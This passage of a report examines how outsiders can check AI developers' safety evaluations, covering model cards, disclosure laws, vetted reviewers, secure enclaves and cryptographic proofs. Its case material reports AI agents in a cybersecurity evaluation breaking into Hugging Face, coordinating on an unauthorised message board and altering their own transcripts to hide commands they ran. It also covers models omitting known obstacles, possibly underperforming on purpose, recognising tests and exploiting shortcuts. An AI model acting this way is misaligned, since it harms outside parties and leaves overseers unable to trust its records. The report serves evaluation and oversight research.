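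Every card failed to meet the same seven criteria. None contained an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark, a full account of how the developer had elicited the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. The missing examples matter most for private tests. For instance, Anthropic's card reports results on 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers can't tell whether these require the model to recall facts or to plan. OpenAI had already shown in 2024 that a developer can publish such questions with the sensitive parts redacted.

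### Which records and code came with the cards

The three cards contain no example questions from these benchmarks, and therefore no full set of transcripts. Outsiders can sometimes get the test items elsewhere. The next table shows what developers made available for one evaluation from each of several 2025 releases. "Not stated" means the card doesn't mention public release or sharing with named reviewers, though the developer may still have shared the material privately.

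| Developer and model | Evaluation | Test items | Transcripts and grade per item | Running code | Analysis code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 (April 2025) | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Original questions public, rewritten ones private | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (May 2025) | Bioweapons knowledge questions | Private | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
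| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Public benchmark | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | CyBench (hacking challenges) | Public benchmark | Not stated | Public framework (Inspect) | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Unnamed chemical and biological tests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | None mentioned | – | – | – | – |

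The entries for xAI, Meta and DeepSeek draw on the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of eight developers. Meta said that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but it didn't disclose the tests' scope or methods. The institute found no mention of chemical, biological, cyber or autonomous research evaluations for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

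Llama 4 and R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. This removes one obstacle to replication, because outsiders can keep testing the same version indefinitely. They can produce their own transcripts but have no detailed published result to compare them with.

Even summaries of a model card can conflict. The Future of Life Institute says Google disclosed human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological tests, but Reed and colleagues found no human baseline for the benchmarks. The two groups may have read different versions of the card, or the institute may have counted the experts who judged the model's open-ended answers as a baseline.

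### Longer documents in 2026

Developers have since published much longer documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on threat modelling, elicitation, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperformed. The report is 217 pages long, plus 14 for the model card, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He welcomed the length but had no way to interpret many of the scores.

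Mowshowitz also accused Google of choosing its comparisons selectively. Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and he observed that Argon always came out ahead. Google could let readers check this by publishing every score for all three models, without releasing any transcripts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, covers many tests, including outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company reported several unwelcome results, including weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and a greater tendency for the models to omit known obstacles when describing their own work.

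OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Mowshowitz notes that scores on some of the biological tests fell slightly, and worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did, but the transcripts might be.

Outsiders also have little time to examine a card before the developer releases a better model. Google's safety report on Argon dates from October 2026. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a successor as Google's strongest model.

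Some outside organisations are getting closer access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Access is vetted and takes place in a secure on-site environment, with rules about what the assessors can publish and when.

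### Has disclosure improved?

Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) cites the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is run mainly by researchers at Stanford. In that edition, only three of 14 major developers had externally reproducible evaluations of intentional harm, such as misuse by criminals. A developer could qualify by publishing the test data or by describing them well enough for an outsider to build something similar, so even those three may not have released their transcripts or scripts.

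Draft government guidelines asked developers to describe their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce them. In response, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that developers could interpret this request in too many different ways, and that a description would often not be enough. It wanted the guidelines to list specific elements, such as prompts and grading models, and to encourage developers to release evaluation data and code. For developers with proprietary software, it suggested releasing only the code that turns test items into prompts. That code would show which prompts the model received, but not how the developer graded its answers.

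*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies between editions, so the averages aren't directly comparable. Because the index also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, a company's total is weak evidence of how much access it gives to its safety evaluations. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model cards were becoming more detailed. That impression and the lower average could both be right if companies write more about safety tests while revealing less about how they build their models.

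### What California requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to publish transcripts or code, or to hire an independent auditor.

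Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the unredacted information for five years. This record-keeping rule does not cover data that was never part of the published document. The developer in the invented example could publish its score of 42.0% without redacting anything, and the rule would not require it to keep its 460 transcripts.

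Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the attorney general would probably need the underlying records to prove that a reported score was misleading.

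### What New York's legislature wanted developers to keep

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger rule on records. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep this information for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

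A developer might have met this rule without keeping the original transcripts, because replication doesn't require them. The rule also didn't require publication.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require them to publish data or code.

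### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include "at least five random samples of inputs and outputs" from it. The AI Office can ask for more. Developers must also keep documentation on their evaluations for at least ten years and, with some exceptions, give qualified independent evaluators access to the model.

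The public gets much less. Developers publish a "summarised version" of the report, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code doesn't require them to publish raw data or analysis code.

Five random samples are better than one example chosen by the developer, but they are too few to check a score. In the invented evaluation, five transcripts drawn at random from the 460 would have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the 60 refusals, and about a 20% chance of including at least one of the 20 wrongly rejected answers. Mohl and colleagues recommend that human readers check about 75 transcripts.

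The AI Office would therefore usually need to request more material to find the grading error. The AI Act lets the Commission demand any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could plausibly include the other 455 transcripts and the grading script. The Commission would have to keep any trade secrets in them confidential.

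## Why do developers withhold data and code, and how strong are the reasons?

Developers can have good reasons to keep some of the material behind a model card private, but no single reason covers all of it:

| Reason | Test items | Transcripts | Grade per run | Analysis code | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Some | Some | No | Only rubrics and answer keys | Rarely |
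| Later models training on the test | Yes | Yes | No | Only rubrics and answer keys | Only if it contains items |
| Privacy of participants | No | Chat logs and notebooks | Only with personal details | No | No |
| Rights of outside suppliers | Yes | Where they quote items | Rarely | The supplier's grader | The supplier's software |
| Commercial value | Rarely | Mainly the reasoning | No | Rarely | Yes |
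| Cost | Low | High if someone must review them | Low | Low | Moderate |

Some studies are never published. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, nine were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations, so the share of unpublished studies may be higher among developers.

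### Dangerous content

Developers have the strongest reason to withhold correct answers. If a "helpful-only" model correctly answered a question about pathogens, the transcript may contain working instructions that an expert has confirmed. Even an unanswered question can reveal which steps specialists find difficult. McCaslin and colleagues call these risks "information/attention hazards".

This justifies withholding those transcripts and sometimes the items, but not the script that computes the mean and the margin of error, which contains no biology. A line such as "item 17: 4 passes out of 10" is harmless too, provided the label doesn't describe the task. The prompt for a grading model needs more care because its rubric may list what a correct answer must contain, but the developer can cut the rubric and publish the rest.

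The danger also has to come from the evaluation whose data is withheld. Hazardous answers in a virology test are no reason to withhold transcripts from a test of whether a coding model cheats.

### Later models training on the test

A published test can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on the Django problem. In a test of dangerous skills, memorised answers make the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. The risk is worse for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only there and look safer than it is.

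Replacing a spoiled test is also expensive. A METR post (2026) by a researcher who worked on the novice biology trial estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, cost $2.9 million.

These are strong reasons to protect private items, answer keys and transcripts, since a transcript usually repeats the question and often contains the answer. They hardly apply to grades, because a future model can't learn the answer to item 17 from a record that an earlier model passed it four times out of ten. The argument is also weaker for a public benchmark, where the questions are already online and the transcripts add only worked solutions.

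### Privacy, and what the novice trial released

Benchmarks have no participants, apart from any experts who grade answers or provide a baseline, so privacy mainly matters for human uplift studies. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, made four things public:

- an appendix to the pre-registration, the plan they filed before participants started
- the statistical analysis plan, which they registered after the study began but before they learned who was in which group
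- the code for both the planned and the later analyses, with instructions for reproducing them
- the program that assigned participants to groups.

Their paper's data statement lists no participant-level records and gives no reason for leaving them out. The code repository may include some, since the instructions would be hard to follow without data, but the paper doesn't mention them. An advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing the study and authorised publication. Two of its members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

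Readers can check the main result without participant records, because they can recompute the risk ratio of 0.79 and the P value of 0.759 from the number of people in each group who completed the core tasks. The paper also explains that the researchers replaced their planned statistical test because so few people succeeded.

The pooled estimate is harder to check. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a model that allows for differences in skill between participants, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). To rerun the model, an outsider needs to know which tasks each participant passed, and the totals for each task don't show this.

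The researchers also cut the amount of virus required to pass one task by 80%, after the study but before they learned who was in which group. They say they did this because participants had received only small volumes of a starting material. An outsider would need the measured amounts to check whether this change affected the results.

Privacy would be a plausible reason to withhold the full records, although the paper doesn't cite it. The researchers collected ages, ethnicities, reasoning scores, search histories and laboratory notebooks. Most participants were undergraduates recruited in the Boston area who spent eight weeks in the same laboratory. Some categories in the demographic tables contain only one person, so a fellow participant could identify that person's row in a full dataset and read everything else in it.

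But rerunning the pooled model doesn't require any of those details. It would only take a table with 153 rows and six columns, one for the group and five for the pass-or-fail results. A seventh column for attendance would let outsiders repeat the separate analysis of regular attenders. Someone might still recognise a rare participant who passed every task, but would learn little else about them.

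Chat logs are much harder to anonymise because people can reveal who they are in any message. They could also contain dangerous information. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the biological materials as low-risk. However, the AI models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), and some of their advice might apply to more dangerous viruses.

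### Test items that belong to someone else

Outside organisations supply some of the tests in model cards. A supplier may use the same private test with several developers, so one developer could spoil it for all of them by publishing the items. The contract may also forbid publication. Readers of model cards benefit from the use of outside tests, because a developer has less opportunity to tailor a test it didn't write.

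The supplier's rights cover its questions, answer keys and grading software, and any transcripts that quote them, but don't normally cover the number of runs or the developer's exclusions and statistical script. Before it signs the contract, a developer can also negotiate the right to publish grades.

Ownership is a weak reason for withholding data when the original test is public. For example, it can't explain why OpenAI keeps its rewritten ProtocolQA questions private, though a wish to keep them out of training data might.

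### Commercial value

Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning in published transcripts. The 460 transcripts from the invented evaluation wouldn't help them much, but a card with dozens of long evaluations could give them thousands of detailed examples. The code that runs an evaluation can be valuable too, because it may contain prompts, tools and ways of managing memory that took a lot of work to develop.

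This is a serious reason to protect those materials, but readers can't interpret a result if they know nothing about the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. ARC Prize's public documentation of both harnesses shows that outsiders can sometimes get a usable account of the set-up even when the model is proprietary.

Developers could protect the most valuable part of the transcripts by removing only the model's reasoning, but this would also hide most signs of test awareness. The analysis code rarely has much commercial value, since the formula for a margin of error is in any statistics textbook. Publishing the code could embarrass a developer whose script drops unfavorable runs, but it wouldn't help a competitor.

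### Cost

The main burden of sharing data is the staff time it takes just before a release. METR says AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned launch. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each transcript for dangerous or private content, 460 transcripts take about 77 hours. Thirty evaluations of that size would take 2,300 hours, more than a working year for one person.

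This is a good argument for publishing a sample of transcripts or releasing them later. It doesn't apply to the grades and scripts, which already exist and need little review. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that filling in new forms by hand duplicates work, and that such documentation has rarely caught on. Their system instead draws on Every Eval Ever, a common format for summary scores and individual results. Software can automatically convert records from Inspect and other evaluation frameworks to this format.

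Cost also doesn't explain why developers leave out details that fit on one line. Reuel and colleagues checked more than 100,000 published results for basic settings, such as the prompt template and the maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside parties provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none. The results cover AI benchmarks in general, so the rates for safety evaluations may differ.

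The high cost of large human studies is a reason to share more of their data. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so few outsiders could repeat it. Preparing a table of 153 rows would cost very little by comparison.

### What partial releases still allow

Developers can often release part of the material in a form that avoids the problem:

| Release | Reasons it helps with | What an outsider can check |
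|---|---|---|
| Redacted transcripts | Danger, privacy, commercial value | Refusals, crashes and any grade that doesn't depend on the cuts |
| Random sample of transcripts | Cost and, in part, training on the test | How common grading errors and other faults are |
| Grades without item names | Danger, training on the test, suppliers' rights | Score, margin of error and pass@k |
| Public items with a held-out set | Training on the test | Everything about the public items |
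| Delayed release | Training on the test, commercial value, cost | Everything, but only after the launch |

**Redaction** can hide the evidence a checker needs. If the 20 grading errors in the invented example came from units of volume, and the developer removed all volumes as hazardous, nobody could find the errors from the published transcripts. The developer should mark every cut and give a reason, so readers at least know which grades they can't check.

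A random sample of 100 of the 460 transcripts would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of the 20 grading errors, but it would expose about 42 of the 46 test items. To protect the test, the developer could instead publish all ten runs of 10 randomly chosen items. If all 20 errors came from two items, however, this sample would have a 61% chance of missing both.

A sample is also much weaker evidence if the developer draws it than if someone else does. A developer that picks the transcripts can easily find 100 without a grading error, since 440 of the 460 have none. Even if it uses a random number generator, it can keep drawing until it likes the result. About one in 150 random samples of 100 would contain none of the errors, and a computer can draw 150 samples almost instantly.

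Hong and colleagues assigned participants to groups using random numbers from a public service run by the US standards institute NIST, and registered in advance which timestamps they would use. A developer could use the same method to sample its transcripts. It would publish a numbered list of file hashes for all of them, name a future timestamp, and use the random number published at that time to select the sample. Anyone could then repeat the draw. This would prevent the developer from choosing among samples, but not from leaving runs off the list.

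**Grades without item names** are useful only if the developer keeps the ten runs of each item together. Otherwise, readers can recompute the 42.0% but not the correct margin of 10.1 points. It helps even more to give each item a random label and use the same label for every model. Suppose an older model took the same test, the success rates of both models have a standard deviation of 35 points between items, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The 95% margin for the difference between the models is then

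1.96 × 35 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8) / 46) = 6.4 points

Without matching labels, a reader would have to treat the two sets of results as independent, and the margin would be 14.3 points. This matters when a developer claims that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

**A held-out set** lets the developer publish some items in full and keep the rest private for future tests. Outsiders can check the public items for bad questions and grading errors. If the developer chose those items at random, the findings are also a fair guide to the private items. Outsiders can also compare a later model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public items suggests that they were in the model's training data. But with 23 items in each set and the same spread as before, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, so a test this small would reveal only severe contamination.

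**Delayed release** works well for a test that the developer no longer uses. Waiting doesn't make dangerous instructions safe to publish, and participants still need privacy years later. A reader who finds the 20 grading errors a year after launch can correct the record but can't influence the decision to release the model. The developer should state the publication date in the model card, because an open-ended promise is easy to forget. The developer can usually publish the analysis code with the card, since few of the reasons for delay apply to it.

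## Can a trusted reviewer or a cryptographic proof replace public access?

A developer with good reasons to keep its 460 transcripts private can still show them to a reviewer under agreed conditions, or use cryptography or special hardware to prove something about them without showing them to anyone. A good reviewer can find grading errors that readers of the model card can't, but readers have to trust the reviewer. Cryptographic and hardware methods require less trust, but they can prove much less about the transcripts than a reviewer can check.

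### How a vetted review works

STREAM lets a developer withhold hazardous details from its model card if an independent reviewer sees them and the card includes the reviewer's statement. The value of such a statement depends on who chose the reviewer, which records the reviewer saw, who drew the sample and what the reviewer was free to publish.

Developers currently choose their own reviewers from a few dozen organisations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who says the companies "can almost dictate terms" to reviewers. A reviewer who needs a company's goodwill to get access again has a reason to be gentle, even if the company doesn't pay them. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that they give it free computing power, that it shares an office with some of their staff, and that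 some of its own staff have close personal relationships with company employees.

Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested pooled industry funding for audits, or a rule that lets developers pay for an audit but not select the auditor, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). How auditors are funded and selected will matter more in 2028, when Illinois starts to require large developers to commission outside audits.

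Published reports rarely explain how the developer chose the reviewer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, and 17 of them gave no information about how the evaluators were selected or paid. The sample included developers' own model cards, where selection and pay matter less, but none of the 20 reports fully described the evaluators' access and resources.

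The reviewer also needs the right records, which in the invented example are the transcripts, the grades, the grading script and a complete list of runs.

If the reviewer draws 75 of the 460 transcripts at random, the sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 20 grading errors. Reading the sample at ten minutes per transcript takes a manageable 12.5 hours. Doing the same for a model card with 30 evaluations of this size would take 375 hours, which is more than two people working full time could complete in 20 business days.

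Outside evaluators often get much less time than that. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although the two had agreed on five. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says these evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio was testing the model rather than auditing OpenAI's records, but an auditor working before a release would face the same deadline.

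Finally, the reviewer has to be able to publish specific findings. For example, it could report that it regraded 75 random transcripts without seeing the original grades and found three correct answers marked wrong. Readers could then estimate that all 460 transcripts contain about 18 such errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 50. Since seven are enough to bring the score on attempted runs to the danger threshold, readers would know that the developer's conclusion is in doubt. They would learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the evaluation and found no serious problems." The specific report would be safe to publish even if every transcript contained hazardous biology.

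### Access to the model and access to the records

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to fill this gap. They treat access to the model, information about the model and time as separate dimensions. The developer's evaluation records are one kind of information:

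| Level | Access to the model | Developer's evaluation records | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, reasoning, versions without safeguards | Assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning (further training), sampling settings and the probabilities of each word | Also detailed descriptions of methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations | Also full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

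Charnock and colleagues interpret the levels as matching three standards named in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They expect the levels to change as practices do.

At AL1 in the table, the developer only has to make assertions to the evaluator about its own tests. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance, stating that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is weaker than an attestation because it comes from the company under review and METR could not check it.

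At AL2, an evaluator could retrain the model on its own data but might never see any of the 460 transcripts. Transcripts appear only at AL3, which Charnock and colleagues describe as experimental, and none of the levels lists the scripts that compute the scores. Someone verifying a published result needs full records but perhaps no access to the model, which is almost the opposite of what AL2 provides. The proposal allows for this, since a developer can offer different levels on different dimensions.

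### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let a team organised by METR examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

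The three reviewers had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had put the datasets together, and it later gave them a more complete set of transcripts. A reviewer who had to accept the first sample could not have obtained that fuller set.

Several conclusions depended on these records. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also found that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face could not have learned either from its own logs.

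The review also found that some agents had found a way to make their transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained such substitutions, all of them small. Even complete records from an honest developer can therefore be wrong if the model can tamper with them during the test.

Wijk and colleagues disclose the limits of their work. OpenAI set the period they could investigate. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the team paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state at the start of the report that, except where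 noted, OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions.

The team of three also had far too much material to read. It relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and its data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

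Readers can check very little of this themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has itself called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to specific training runs, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

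### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the response from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI. In an open letter, the Forum asked for:

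- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor
- freedom to publish results
- access to the company's board
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators in each company, with different perspectives and specialities.

An internal assessor can presumably read transcripts and grading scripts, so the first condition would give evaluators everything they need to check a model card. Freedom to publish may be harder to get. The Hugging Face review would not have met this condition because OpenAI could redact the report, and the embedded assessments OpenAI later announced also restrict publication.

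Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, and that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a more basic objection in its title. An evaluator can have access to a company's offices and systems without having checked anything. Readers learn something only when the evaluator reports which claim it tested, which records it used and what it found.

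OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar argument and gives two examples in which records changed how a result was interpreted. In one, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

In the other example, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, so its high scores may be weaker evidence of good behaviour than they appear. In both cases, access was useful because the evaluators looked for a specific problem and reported its effect.

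The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Public records may still go unchecked, as may have happened with the mistake in METR's statistical model. A reviewer with a contract and a deadline will at least look at the records, but the public then depends on that reviewer's skill and independence.

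### Fixing a file with a hash

The simplest technical method is to publish a file's hash, the kind of fingerprint that Bronder used for the game logs. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of its test plan before the first run and reveal the plan later. Anyone can then confirm that the developer didn't raise its danger threshold from 40% to 50% after seeing the results. The check takes a fraction of a second, whatever the model's size, because it doesn't involve running the model.

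Short or predictable files need an extra step. If a file contained only the score, a reader could hash all 1,001 percentages with one decimal place and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number r to the file m before it computes the hash:

c = H(r, m)

The developer publishes the hash c immediately and reveals the random value r and the file m later. Readers can then check that the file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true. A developer could also publish hashes of three different plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so readers need to know how many hashes it published for each evaluation.

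### Certifying a program with trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a record of which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to run an evaluation when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

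1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test items and code.
3. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a record that links the result to hashes of the model, the items and the code. The enclave publishes this record in a public log.

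The auditor never sees the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and the developer never sees the test items. If the developer also runs the released model in an enclave, users can check that it is the model the auditor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a version of Llama-3.1 that has 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ordinary processor.)

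If each of the 460 invented runs used 50,000 tokens, the evaluation would cost about $1,300 in the enclave and $28 on the GPU. At the measured speed of 1.84 tokens per second, one enclave would need about 145 days.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. In a test of dangerous skills, a similar drop in score would make the model look safer than the version people use.

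Enclaves on some newer GPUs avoid most of the extra computation. In an August 2026 pilot, AVERI used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in Google's 2.5 family, on safety prompts that Google couldn't see. According to MINT Research, the technical report lists the extra computation as below 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements rather than the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. A 2024 demonstration used GPT-2, a much older model, and five test items.

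The pilot didn't fully achieve the intended separation. Some of Google's code remained secret, so AVERI had to accept a set-up it couldn't fully inspect. Google's own services also sign and verify the hardware's records, so the evaluator has to place some trust in the company it is evaluating. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and no safety score was published.

The same hardware could run a much simpler check on a model card. The developer could load its private transcripts, their stored grades and its public analysis script into an enclave, which would output 42.0% and a signed record. Outsiders could then confirm that the published script produced the published figure from a fixed set of files. This would close one of the gaps left when a developer shares only its code. It would also take little computation, because averaging 460 grades doesn't require running the model.

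### Proving a score with mathematics

A developer can publish a zero-knowledge proof that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the model's weights. This method doesn't require special hardware.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied cryptographic proofs to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software translates the model's calculations into equations and produces a proof for each test item. The developer can publish all the proofs together or create a further proof that reveals only the overall score.

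The main obstacle was the amount of computing required. South and colleagues' largest language model had only 250,000 parameters, about 32,000 times fewer than the Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues tested. Proving one step of its output took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file, but verifying the proof took only 2.7 seconds. A language model takes one step per token, so proving a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours of computing, although several computers could share the work. South and colleagues considered the system too slow for leading models at the time. Later systems may be much faster.

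| Method | What it proves | Measured cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The file hasn't changed since publication | Negligible | Any, since the model doesn't run |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | A given model, program and set of items produced the result | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed |
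| Enclave on a GPU (AVERI pilot) | The same, apart from the code AVERI couldn't inspect | Not measured in the pilot; under 5% extra according to NVIDIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | A model with fixed, secret weights gave these answers | 46 minutes to prove one step of a small language model | Image decoder, about 1.07 million parameters |

### Bad tests and unreported runs

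None of these methods shows that the test was sound. An enclave would certify the invented score of 42.0% despite all 20 grading errors. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Someone still has to read the items and transcripts to find such errors.

The methods also don't show that the developer reported its unfavourable runs. A developer with its own test can run it as often as it likes outside the enclave, then certify only the set-up that gives the lowest score. Even with the same set-up, it could repeat the whole invented evaluation five times in the enclave and publish the lowest result. If the items' success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points, as before, this would typically lower the score by about 2 points. Choosing a less capable harness could lower it much more.

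An auditor can prevent such rehearsals by keeping the test items secret until they are in the enclave, as AVERI did with Google. The developer could still suppress an unwelcome result unless both sides agree beforehand to publish any result. A secret outside test also doesn't check the developer's own evaluations, which produce many of the results in model cards.

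## Which level of access should a model card state and offer?

A rule about access could require a developer to state which materials exist and who can get them, or to provide some of them. A developer can meet the first requirement without sharing anything, so a good reason for keeping transcripts private is not a reason for omitting any mention of them from the model card.

### Stating the level of access

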